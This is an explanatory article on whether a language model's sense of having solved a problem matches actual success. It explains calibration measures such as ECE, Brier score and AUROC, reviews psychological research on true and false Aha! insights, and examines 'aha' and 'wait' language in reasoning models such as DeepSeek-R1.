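# When a language model's sense of having solved a problem diverges from solving it

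## What it means for a model to take a problem as solved, and how the error is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. With enough text to learn from, it can answer questions, write software and attempt proofs, and mathematicians now try such models on unsolved problems. According to *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), any mathematician who has used a model on a research problem has seen it describe a "wonderful insight" that will surely finish the proof, then spent several hours on the idea without making any progress.

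We can't tell from a single failure whether a model was wrong to put its chance of success at 90%, because it should fail one time in ten even if that estimate is right. To find out, we need many problems, with a record for each of what the model signalled and whether it solved the problem. We first have to decide which signals to record, and when.

### How a reasoning model reaches an answer

For hard problems, people mostly use reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made one. DeepSeek used a template in which the model writes its reasoning, called the reasoning trace, between one pair of markers and its final answer between another.

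Training then proceeds by trial and error. The model receives a question whose answer the developers know and writes several complete attempts. A rule compares each final answer with the known one, and the developers update the model to make the attempts with matching answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same work, adds that answers to mathematics questions must appear in a fixed form, such as a box, so that the rule can find them. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run.

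Apart from a reward for using the markers, the rule scores only the final answer. Training can therefore reinforce a sentence in the trace such as "that settles it" even when it is false, as long as it occurs often enough in attempts that reach a correct answer.

### Three signals

The most visible signal is the wording in the trace. Models write "wait", "aha" or "let's re-evaluate", and sometimes they do switch approaches at that point, which makes it a reasoning shift. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had a second model, GPT-4o, use a fixed rubric to label whether each trace contained a shift. On a set of mathematics problems, its labels agreed with a human majority vote at a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Comparing the labels with whether each answer was right shows how often shifts and correct answers occur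 together.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to reading "aha" in a model's reasoning trace as a sudden realisation, since all that has changed from one word to the next is that the model has one more word of input. They also point out that some products, including OpenAI's o1, hide the trace and show a tidied summary, so a user may not be reading the model's working.

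Stated confidence is the probability or phrase that a model gives for its answer being right. Researchers mostly just ask for it. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had models put a number between 0 and 1 on every option of a multiple-choice question, and rescaled the numbers when they failed to add up to 1. (One can also skip the asking and look at the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as its next word. The two kinds of number needn't agree.)

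The internal correctness signal is harder to measure. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher collects these lists for questions with known answers, then fits a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers that predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, did this with prompts that asked only for an answer and never mentioned confidence. In one small model, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model got a question right over repeated tries. So activations can contain information about likely success even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, and the confidence the model later states may or may not reflect that information.

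### Three moments

A forecast is the probability of success that a model gives before it attempts a problem. A judgement after answering is made when the model has a solution to look at. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) collects both for every question by having the model estimate its chance of success, answer, and then estimate the chance that its answer is right. Someone can use the forecast to decide whether to commit the hours or the computing budget to a problem, and the later judgement to decide whether to accept the answer.

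A forecast also needs to specify its conditions more fully than it usually does. "I have a 70% chance of solving this" means little unless the reader knows which tools the model can use, how much time it has, and who or what judges the solution.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a software engineer who wants to know whether an AI coding agent will fix a bug. Before work starts, one copy of the model estimates a 72% chance of success. Another copy, watching the work under way, estimates 78%. A reviewer looking at the finished patch estimates 92%, and a reviewer told to hunt for bugs still estimates 85%. Confidence rises as there is more of the work to look at, but the patch fails.

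The last moment is the public claim, when somebody announces that a model has solved a problem. These claims often come without a probability. They are also a biased sample, because people publish only the attempts that look like successes. A model whose judgements after answering are reasonable on average can therefore still be wrong in a large share of the published claims.

### Why none of this needs a feeling

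People often have an Aha! experience when they solve a puzzle, but it sometimes accompanies a wrong solution. Measurements of a language model compare a recorded signal with an outcome, and don't address whether the model feels anything.

Animal research has a precedent for this. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) cites work on rats that wait longer for a food reward after some decisions than after others, and whose waiting times line up with the confidence that people and monkeys report. Researchers can use these waiting times without settling what the rats experience.

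*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) takes the same approach to models. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, planted known concepts in a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Lindsey calls this functional awareness, draws no conclusions about subjective experience, and warns that much of what models add about their inner life may be made up.

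The measures wouldn't reveal experience even in people. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) imagine someone who hallucinates a target, sees it vividly and reports it with full confidence. That person scores badly because the score compares confidence with whether the target was there, not with what the person saw. It seems wise to be just as cautious about inferring experience from a model's score, especially since researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition (the monitoring and control of one's own thinking) for language models, as Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*.

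### The measures

For each problem i out of N, the model gives a probability pᵢ, and the outcome yᵢ is 1 if the model solved the problem and 0 if it didn't.

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities and the frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, then of all the problems on which it says 80%, it solves 80%. The crudest check compares two averages:

overconfidence = mean of pᵢ − mean of yᵢ

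Across eleven models and several question sets, Michael and colleagues found mean confidence of 88% against accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points. Averaging can make a model look better calibrated than it is on either hard or easy questions, because overconfidence on the hard ones cancels underconfidence on the easy ones. In one task, which asked models to guess a person's age at death, confidence was 34.2% on the hardest items, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% on the easiest, where the true chance was 92.0%.

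Expected calibration error (ECE) stops the cancelling. One sorts the problems into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin without its sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of problems nₖ in it:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × | mean p in bin k − mean y in bin k |

A perfect ECE is zero. ECE doesn't show whether the model was too sure or not sure enough, so careful papers also report overconfidence. ECE also depends on how confidence levels are divided into bins. Khaitan and colleagues use five bins, starting at 50%, while Michael and colleagues use eleven, with one reserved for exact certainty, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

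The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared error:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Again, a score of zero is perfect. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so a model that scores higher than that would have done better by always answering 50%.

AUROC measures something else, ranking ability. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the meaning is simpler than the name. Pick one solved problem and one failed problem at random. AUROC is the probability that the solved one had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

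AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures)

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order matters. Halve every probability and AUROC stays exactly where it was.

### Ten problems

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its answer on each of ten problems and solves six. Its mean confidence is 0.90 and its success rate is 0.60, so the calibration gap is 0.30. The squared error is 0.01 for each of the six successes and 0.81 for each of the four failures, and the average of these is a Brier score of 0.33. All 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a success and a failure are tied in confidence, so AUROC is 0.5.

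Now suppose it had said 95% on the six it solved and 85% on the four it failed.

| | 90% on all ten | 95% on the six solved, 85% on the four failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overconfidence | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ECE, bins 0.1 wide | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The second model's confidence ranks every success above every failure, but its mean confidence is still 31 points too high. Its ECE is worse, at 0.37, because its confidence is 5 points too low on the six successes and 85 points too high on the four failures (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37). Anyone choosing between the two models on ECE alone would pick the one whose confidence gives no information about which answers to trust.

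The Brier score moves the other way because it mixes the two qualities. Fleming and Lau give the standard decomposition, which is the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration penalty, minus a term called resolution that measures how well the confidence levels separate successes from failures. For the flat 90% this comes to 0.24 + 0.09 − 0 = 0.33, and for the split answers it is 0.24 + 0.29 − 0.24 = 0.29. The calibration penalty rises by 0.20, but resolution rises by 0.24, so the score falls. Both models still do worse than a constant 50%.

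### Bias and sensitivity

Psychologists studied this problem in people long before language models existed. Fleming and Lau distinguish metacognitive bias, a person's overall level of confidence whether they are right or wrong, from metacognitive sensitivity, how well that confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. AUROC measures sensitivity, so it doesn't detect overconfidence, which is a bias. An underconfident person and an overconfident one can have the same sensitivity, but their stated confidence has to be handled differently.

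For an overseer, meaning whoever must decide whether to act on the model's claim, a record of past results is enough to correct the 95-and-85 model, by treating answers given at 95% as correct and those at 85% as wrong. With the model that always reports 90%, the overseer can subtract thirty points to get the average right, but still can't tell which four answers are wrong.

Real models show the same split between ranking and calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model that predicts real-world events. A probe on the model's activations ranked answers almost as well as its stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Answers to which the model gave 93% confidence were right 70% of the time. Kaddour and colleagues report a starker case, in which fitting a simple curve from a coding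 model's stated probabilities to the actual results lowered the ECE to 0.01, which is nearly perfect. Such a curve doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58 and the probabilities remained almost useless for telling a good patch from a bad one.

AUROC also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of problems. Fleming and Lau assume tasks of roughly constant difficulty, but difficulty varies widely in a typical test set for language models. If half the questions are trivial and half hopeless, a model can get a high AUROC by separating the two groups, even if it can't tell a sound solution from an unsound one on a problem of middling difficulty. Psychologists correct for this with metacognitive efficiency, which compares a person's sensitivity with the best that their performance on the task would allow. Liu and colleagues note that this measure generally requires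 constrained answer formats, so it is hard to apply to a model that writes free text, let alone a proof.

### What counts as solved

All of these formulas take yᵢ as given, and on an ordinary test it nearly is. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro check whether the model's answer matches the key, ignoring differences of case, spacing and punctuation. Software is checked by running tests. Matching against a key ignores the working, so a lucky guess counts as a success, but a program can mark a million answers this way and two laboratories will get the same marks.

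Khaitan and colleagues asked a model to forecast its own success on 100 open conjectures. They stress that even unpublished test problems usually have answers known to the people who wrote them, whereas somebody has to judge a claimed solution to an open conjecture afresh. They chose geometric analysis partly because their team included specialists in it, and they also had the proofs checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. People must still decide whether the statement proved is the one the original author meant, whether a reduction to an easier problem counts, and whether the result was already in print.

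Failure is also harder to score on open conjectures than on test questions, where a wrong answer stays wrong. A conjecture that is still open when the study ends gets a 0, which means only that this model didn't solve it with these tools in the time allowed. With another month, the model might solve some of these conjectures, and its measured overconfidence would then shrink even though its forecasts hadn't changed.

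## When the human Aha! feeling is right and when it misleads

Psychologists who study the Aha! experience mostly use puzzles with known answers, so they rarely disagree about whether a solution is correct. They ask people how a solution felt, mark it right or wrong, and check how often the feeling matches the result. When the feeling comes with a wrong solution, they call it a false insight. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016) mention in *Insight Is Not in the Problem* that the mathematician Henri Poincaré had noticed false insights long before researchers measured them.

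### Feelings before the answer and after it

In 1986 the psychologist Janet Metcalfe asked people to rate, at regular intervals while they worked on a puzzle, how "warm" (close to the solution) they felt. *What about False Insights?* (Danek and Wiley, 2017) reports that for 76% of the right solutions, the ratings stayed flat and then jumped when the solution came. A gradual rise was more common before wrong solutions than before right ones, but 52% of the wrong solutions also came with a jump.

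A jump is therefore only weak evidence. Take someone who gets half of these puzzles right. After a jump, the chance that the answer is right goes up from 50% to about 59%, and without a jump it drops to 33%. The slow climb is the more useful signal, and it's a bad sign. (Metcalfe also found that people couldn't predict which puzzles of this kind they would go on to solve, so their forecasts were poor as well.)

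Thirty years later, Carola Salvi and colleagues ran four experiments with four kinds of puzzle: anagrams, rebus puzzles, degraded pictures, and word triples where the task is to find a fourth word that goes with all three (*cheese* goes with *cottage*, *Swiss* and *cake*). After each solution, people reported whether they had reached it by insight or by step-by-step analysis. Insight solutions were correct more often than analytic ones on every kind of puzzle. Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues (2023) went back to Salvi's data for *Insight and the selection of ideas* and reported that 92% of the insights were correct.

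Webb and colleagues saw a conflict between Metcalfe's results and Salvi's. Metcalfe's participants often felt very close to the solution when their answer was plausible, inelegant and wrong, whereas in Salvi's experiments a strong Aha! feeling was associated with a correct answer. Webb and colleagues suspected that the choice of puzzles or the rating scales might explain the difference.

The timing of the ratings probably explains most of the apparent disagreement between Metcalfe and Salvi. *How and When?* (Ishikawa, Toshima and Mogi, 2019) separates what people feel before they reach a solution from what they feel afterwards. People rate their warmth before they have the answer. If the rating climbs steadily, they are probably assembling an answer from parts that already seem to fit, and they may stop when it looks good enough. People report an Aha! after they have a complete answer, which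 they can check against the question. On this reading the two studies agree, because sudden solutions were better in both.

Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, collected both kinds of rating on the same problems. They showed 51 students 32 short films of magic tricks and asked how each trick worked. The students rated their warmth up to five times per trick, then gave a solution, their confidence in it, and whether it had come as an insight. Insight solutions were more accurate and the students were more confident in them, as in Salvi's experiments, but warmth beforehand didn't differ between the two kinds of solution. So the feeling after the answer carried information that the earlier ratings lacked. The experiment didn't reproduce Metcalfe's earlier finding that warmth ratings stay flat and then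 jump, and that pattern may depend on the puzzle.

### How much the feeling tells

The 92% figure doesn't carry over to other puzzles. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports the same comparison for about 430 people on three word puzzles, and insight solutions were right more often than analytic ones on all three. On word triples like Salvi's, 63% of insight solutions and 38% of analytic ones were right. On the second puzzle, the rates were 63% and 34%. On the third, they were 38% and 19%, so insight solutions there were twice as likely to be right as analytic ones but still wrong more often than not.

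Some of the advantage may come from wrong guesses among the analytic answers. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* (Threadgold, Marsh and Ball, 2018) sets out Salvi's own explanation. Someone working step by step has a partial idea to write down when time is short, and such guesses are often wrong. An insight comes complete or not at all, so someone still waiting for one when time runs out writes nothing. Since the researchers compare only the answers people gave, these blanks don't count against insight.

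How closely the Aha! feeling tracks success also depends on the kind of problem. Webb and colleagues gave students riddles that invite a false start. One asks when water lilies cover half a lake if they double in area every day and cover all of it on day 60. The answer is day 59, though many people say 30. Students who solved more of these riddles also reported stronger Aha! feelings, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.41 for word triples, but only 0.02 for problems that yield to steady deduction, such as finding the two heavy coins among four in two weighings, even though these problems, like the riddles, have one right answer.

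Danek and Wiley looked at the wrong answers, which most earlier researchers had thrown away. They showed 70 students films of 37 magic tricks, up to three times each, and asked them to explain each trick and rate their Aha! experience from 0 to 100. Two of the tricks were never solved. For the other 35, the students gave 1,778 explanations, of which 654 were right. The average Aha! rating was 66.5 for right explanations and 52.3 for wrong ones. The students weren't told whether their answers were right, so this difference wasn't just a response to feedback.

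The ratings for right and wrong explanations overlapped considerably. Of the 1,124 wrong explanations, 417 (37%) got a higher Aha! rating than the average right one, which was 66.5. Wrong explanations were so common that they received most of the ratings above 66.5, unless nearly two thirds of the right ones were also above it. If problems are hard enough, a strong Aha! feeling can accompany more wrong answers than right ones, even though the feeling is stronger on average for right answers. The same should happen on research problems, where most ideas fail.

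Danek and Wiley also asked what makes up the feeling. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty predicted the Aha! rating for both right and wrong explanations, while relief predicted it only for right ones and surprise only for wrong ones. *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight*, a review of this research, links correct solutions to a sense of closure, which would fit the finding about relief. But the difference is small, and it would be hard to use to judge one's own insight, since a false insight also feels pleasant, sudden and certain, and the person has no true one to compare it with.

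Certainty is a special case, because the instructions had described an Aha! moment as one in which you are fairly confident without checking. People who follow that description will report certainty whenever they report an Aha! moment. Hedne and colleagues left confidence out of their description and still found that students were more confident in solutions reached by insight. But confidence predicted accuracy better for solutions reached without insight. When the students later chose among several possible solutions, they were more likely to stick with a wrong answer if it had come to them as an insight.

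### Why a feeling would track the truth

The first of two explanations is based on processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in or thinks it through. Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber proposed in 2010 that an Aha! experience is a response to a sudden rise in fluency. Moroshkina, Savina and colleagues (2022) describe this account in *How Difficult Was It?*. While people are stuck, the parts of the problem don't fit together and thinking about them is slow. When a solution arrives, the whole problem suddenly becomes easy to think about. Other experiments had already shown that ease brings pleasure and makes things seem true. On this account, the solver feels pleasure and a sense of truth, and attributes both to the solution being correct.

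That is usually a fair inference, since a right answer makes everything fit. But ease can have other causes. Topolinski and Reber showed people a problem and then a proposed solution, and varied the delay between them. People judged a solution truer when it appeared sooner, although the delay had no bearing on whether it was right.

Moroshkina and colleagues note that the account doesn't explain why some solutions raise fluency more abruptly than others. They also tested one of its predictions on 120 Russian speakers. If an Aha! comes from sudden ease, a problem solved with an Aha! should seem easier in retrospect than an equally hard one solved without it. This held when people had failed and then had an Aha! on seeing the answer, but not when they had found the answer themselves, which is the case that matters most here.

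Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues call the second explanation the Eureka heuristic. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that works well enough on average. Experiments with hidden hints suggest that much of the work on a hard problem happens outside awareness, so when an idea surfaces, people can't inspect the steps that led to it and need another way to decide whether to take it seriously. On this account, they use the Aha! feeling, whose strength depends on how well the idea fits with what they already know. The feeling draws their attention to the idea and gives them enough confidence to act on it without delay.

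They also suggest a mechanism in the brain. In the theory they use, the brain constantly predicts what comes next and revises its model when a prediction fails. Suddenly reorganising the problem produces a large mismatch with the old model, and dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, sets how much weight the mismatch gets. On this account, the feeling of insight is the experience of giving a new idea a lot of weight. This mechanism is more speculative than the rest, and the behavioural predictions don't depend on it.

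In one experiment, people squeezed a device that measured their grip when they had an Aha! moment. Without meaning to, they squeezed harder when the insight was stronger, and the harder they squeezed, the more likely they were to be right. This result fits both explanations. It also addresses a concern about the other studies, that people lower their Aha! rating when an answer starts to look wrong, because here they squeezed before they had checked anything.

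The explanations differ on what should make the Aha! feeling mislead. If the feeling comes from ease, anything that makes thinking easier at the right moment could set it off. If it comes from fit with existing knowledge, people who have absorbed something misleading should have strong insights that are wrong. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) proposed the heuristic before most of the experiments on misplaced insight, so those experiments could test it. All of this work concerns people, and whether "aha" in a model's reasoning goes with right answers has to be measured separately.

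### Planting a false insight

Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, found a way to induce false insights. In their first experiment, 150 students studied a list of ten related words, such as *flowerpot*, *shovel* and *seedling*, supposedly for a memory test. They then solved four anagrams. Three were of a word from the list, a related word that hadn't been on it, and a random word. The fourth, meant to mislead, was an anagram of *endanger* with the letters arranged to look as much as possible like *gardener*.

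The two words differ by a single letter. *Gardener* has two Rs and *endanger* has one, so counting the letters would have ruled out *gardener*. Students gave a wrong answer and reported an Aha! with it on 37% of the trap trials, compared with between 7% and 9% for the other three kinds of anagram.

A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the two parts of the trap separately. Some people got a list of unrelated words instead of the misleading one, some got letters in random order instead of the look-alike arrangement, and some got both changes. The rate of false insights on the trap anagrams was 24% with the misleading list and the look-alike letters together, 12% with the list alone, and 7% with the letters alone. Neither of the last two rates was reliably different from the 9% among people who got neither. False insights became more common only when people already had an idea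 in mind and then saw something that looked like a match for it.

False insights were slightly weaker than true ones in both experiments. Among people who had at least one of each, the average strength on a ten-point scale was 5.8 for false insights and 6.1 for true ones in the first experiment, and 5.4 and 6.1 in the second. Ratings differ by about two points from person to person, so no one could use a gap that small to tell right answers from wrong ones.

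The result supports the Eureka heuristic, since seeing ten words was enough to change which answer seemed to fit. It doesn't rule out the fluency account, because the list would also have made *gardener* come to mind more easily. Grimmer and colleagues also leave open how people arrived at the wrong word. Some may have worked out that the anagrams tended to relate to the list and deliberately looked for a match, although the researchers think this is unlikely when people reported an Aha! feeling.

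### Certainty from somewhere else

In a false insight, the Aha! feeling is about the solution that caused it, whereas in Aha! misattribution, people treat a feeling caused by one thing as evidence for something else happening at the same time.

Sonya Dougal and Jonathan Schooler showed this for memory in 2007. People studied 60 words, then tried to solve anagrams and said after each one whether the solution was a word they had studied. They were more likely to recognise a word if they had solved its anagram than if they had failed to. Dougal and Schooler called the effect "discovery misattribution", because people mistook the feeling of solving for the feeling of remembering. The effect recurred in five further experiments, and Grimmer and colleagues note that it shrank when there was a delay between the anagram and the memory question.

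In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) studied how Aha! moments affect judgments of truth rather than memory. They gave 300 participants statements with one word scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Participants tried to unscramble the word, then rated how true the statement was. They rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false, and the effect was strongest when they reported an Aha! moment.

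The effect size usually cited for this experiment, d = 0.629, applies to the cases with an Aha!, not to solving an anagram in general. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) When mostly the same team planned their next study, they took 0.321 as the weakest effect in the earlier one.

The next study, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), used statements that nobody can look up. People saw an incomplete claim, such as "Free will is a powerful ____", above an anagram of the missing word, "oinliusl", which they had 15 seconds to solve. Then they saw the full claim, rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and said whether they'd had an Aha! moment while solving the anagram. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, analysed the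 results, and then repeated the study with another 1,500.

In the first sample, the average rating was 7.21 with an Aha! and 6.35 without, just above and just below the middle of the scale. In the second, it was 7.34 with an Aha! and 6.52 without. The effect sizes were 0.23 and 0.25, much smaller than 0.629. Among anagrams that people had solved correctly, the effect size was still 0.23 in both samples.

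Researchers can't assign Aha! moments at random, so believing a claim might make an Aha! moment more likely, rather than the other way round. Perhaps people who already think that free will is an illusion find the missing word more easily and enjoy finding it more. The researchers checked for this and found that the most believable claims produced about as many Aha! moments as the least believable ones. That is some evidence against this explanation, but it compares claims with each other and doesn't show whether each person had more Aha! moments on the claims they already believed.

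A second experiment tested timing. Some people solved the anagram within the claim, as before, while others solved it first, waited ten seconds, and then saw the claim. The average rating was 6.94 without the wait and 5.98 with it. People who rated the claims before solving any anagram averaged 5.90, so a ten-second wait removed nearly the whole effect. An Aha! raised the rating by almost a point when the claim appeared with the anagram, and by a statistically negligible 0.18 after the wait.

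In these experiments, the researchers excluded anyone who solved none or all of the anagrams, and anyone who had an Aha! on none or all of them. The second experiment recruited 1,564 people and analysed data from 676. When the researchers analysed only correctly solved anagrams, the difference between an immediate and a delayed claim was no longer statistically significant. The effect of an Aha! on belief has appeared in several large samples, but it is small. It is less certain how much the timing matters for the Aha! itself, apart from the solving.

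Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues argue that fluency can't be the whole story, since the Aha! made a difference even among anagrams that people had solved. That argument is weaker than it looks, because some solved anagrams come more easily than others, and the easy ones may be the ones that produce an Aha!. Their other argument is harder to answer. In the first experiment, a separate group simply read the complete claims, which is the easiest task of all, and gave them lower ratings than the people who had to struggle with anagrams. (The anagram group had also lost many more people, so the comparison isn't clean.)

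People who want to persuade others can use this effect. Matthew Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, gives the example of bus and train advertisements that contain a small riddle. Readers enjoy solving it and may attribute some of that pleasure to the product.

### Writers and physicists after six months

The puzzles so far take seconds or minutes. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) looked at professional work over half a year, using a 2019 diary study by Shelly Gable and colleagues. That study followed 45 physicists from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California and 53 professional writers recruited through the magazine of the Writers Guild of America. Every evening for two weeks, they described their most creative idea of the day, if they'd had one, rated its creativity from 1 to 7, and said whether it had felt like an Aha! moment.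 Six months later, about 94% of them reread their descriptions and rated the ideas again.

The original analysis pooled the two professions and found that Aha! ideas lost more of their appeal than other ideas did. McGuinness and colleagues analyzed each profession separately.

| | Same evening | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, Aha! ideas | 5.07 | 4.59 | −0.48 |
| Writers, other ideas | 3.95 | 4.33 | +0.38 |
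| Physicists, Aha! ideas | 3.98 | 4.45 | +0.47 |
| Physicists, other ideas | 3.16 | 3.80 | +0.64 |

Only the writers' ratings of their Aha! ideas fell. (The paper's text gives the fall as 0.38 and the rise for the writers' other ideas as 0.48, but its averages imply that these two figures are swapped.) On the evening of the day they had the ideas, writers rated their Aha! ideas 1.12 points higher than their other ideas, and six months later the gap was 0.26. McGuinness and colleagues call the early excess the Aha! glow, and they explain it by the kinds of problems physicists and writers work on. A physicist's problem usually has one solution, which the physicist can check against theory and calculation. A story can go well in many ways, and a writer who has just had an idea has nothing to check it against.

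The physicists' ratings of their Aha! ideas rose over six months, but their ratings of their other ideas rose slightly more, so the feeling didn't predict which ideas would gain in value. The physicists still rated their Aha! ideas higher than the rest, by 0.82 points at first and by 0.65 points after six months.

At both dates, people rated their own ideas, and no editor or fellow physicist rated them. The question was also about creativity, and a creative idea in physics can be false. A physicist might still admire an idea six months after a calculation has shown it to be wrong. The study therefore shows how well a first impression lasts, which is related to whether the idea was good but isn't the same thing.

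The two groups also differ in age and gender. The physicists averaged 35 years old and the writers 50, and 8 of the 45 physicists were women, compared with 28 of the 53 writers. Their work overlaps as well, since physicists sometimes do open-ended work, such as devising a new theory, and writers sometimes face a plot hole with only one fix. Mood could also play a part, because participants felt more inspired and self-confident on days with an Aha! moment. A good day might raise both the feeling and the rating without either causing the other.

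### The same people on two kinds of task

To avoid the differences between professions, McGuinness and colleagues had 100 people do both kinds of task in a laboratory. In one, people had 30 seconds for each of 30 word triples. In the other, they came up with five creative uses each for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After every answer, they rated the strength of any insight from 0 to 10. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in each word and the creativity of each use. Two judges, who didn't see these ratings, scored the uses for creativity.

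The researchers then calculated the correlation between strength of insight and answer quality for each person. The average was 0.59 on the word triples and 0.16 on the uses, so insight accounted for about 35% of the variation in quality on the first task and 3% on the second.

For each extra point of insight, people rated the creativity of their own idea 0.27 points higher, but judges rated it only 0.08 points higher. Overestimation therefore grew by 0.19 points with each point of insight. The researchers had predicted that insight would be unrelated to the judges' scores, but ideas that came with a stronger feeling of insight were slightly better than the same person's other ideas. People who had stronger insights overall thought more highly of their ideas, although those ideas weren't better than other people's.

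Two features of the design probably exaggerate the contrast between 0.59 and 0.16. The word triples have an answer key, but the brick responses are scored by judges, who can disagree, and noise in their scores lowers the correlation. McGuinness and colleagues acknowledge this, though their judges agreed fairly well. The second feature raises the figure for the word triples. The instructions told people to write a best guess if they had no answer. Someone who guesses knows it, reports no insight, and is usually wrong, so part of the 0.59 comes from people noticing that they hadn't found an answer. That is easier than telling a convincing wrong word from the right one. A model can similarly get a high AUROC by separating trivial questions from hopeless ones.

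Overestimating a new idea may be useful. In both studies, people reported more motivation when they had more or stronger insights, and McGuinness and colleagues suggest that overestimation keeps people working on ideas whose worth only becomes clear later. Their data can't show whether insight causes the motivation or whether motivated people have more insights.

### When the feeling deserves trust

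Sound background knowledge matters most if the Eureka heuristic is right. Grimmer and colleagues recall the mathematician Yitang Zhang, who said of the moment he found a result on gaps between prime numbers, "I immediately realized that it would work", and then needed months to prove it. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues recall another mathematician, John Nash, who had delusions during a long mental illness. Asked why he believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world, Nash said that these ideas "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". The feeling had presumably been a good guide in mathematics, where he had a lifetime of correct knowledge. Famous anecdotes are a poor guide to how often the feeling is right, though, because mathematicians who were equally sure but spent months finding out they were wrong are rarely written about.

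Moroshkina and colleagues cite a study in which people with expertise in a problem solved it faster and were less likely to have an Aha! moment. If this holds generally, the lack of an Aha! is no reason to doubt an expert's answer.

The Aha! feeling is also more reliable when a problem has a single right answer, although the coin-weighing problems show that this isn't enough. Research mathematics meets this condition only in part. A finished proof is right or wrong, but an idea for a proof is a guess that one of many possible approaches will work, and there may be nothing to check it against yet. The "wonderful insight" that seems sure to finish the proof could be closer to a writer's idea for a story than to the fourth word that solves a word triple. No one has yet measured Aha! experiences on open conjectures to find out.

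Finally, the feeling shouldn't come from something other than the idea being judged. Anagrams and clever advertisements are mild examples of such outside sources. Psychedelic drugs such as LSD may be a more drastic one. McGuinness and colleagues mention a theory that these drugs loosen people's existing beliefs and so produce many powerful insights that nothing has filtered for accuracy. A pause can help in the mild cases, since after ten seconds the pleasure of solving an anagram no longer carried over to the claim about free will. It probably helps less when an insight grew out of a mistaken belief, because the belief is still there afterward.

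## Aha! language in a model's reasoning

The claim that language models have Aha! moments goes back to an example DeepSeek published in early 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* shows part of a reasoning trace from R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by trial and error, without worked solutions. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice, gets an equation containing x⁴, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returns to the original equation and starts again.

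DeepSeek's researchers took this as a sign that a model can teach itself to rethink a problem if it has the right incentives, but the example doesn't show that much. The second attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first did, and the printed excerpt stops before the model reaches an answer, so a reader can't tell whether the approach changed or whether the restart helped.

The researchers also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and spiked after step 8,000. But the model's responses grew longer throughout training, and the developers doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, so some of the increase may be due to there being more text.

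### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 cases, developers had applied trial-and-error training to a model that almost never wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the model still almost never wrote "wait". By contrast, 13 of 14 such models started writing it after developers trained them on existing reasoning traces. So models can get much better at mathematics without using the word, and they mostly learn it from text that already contains it.

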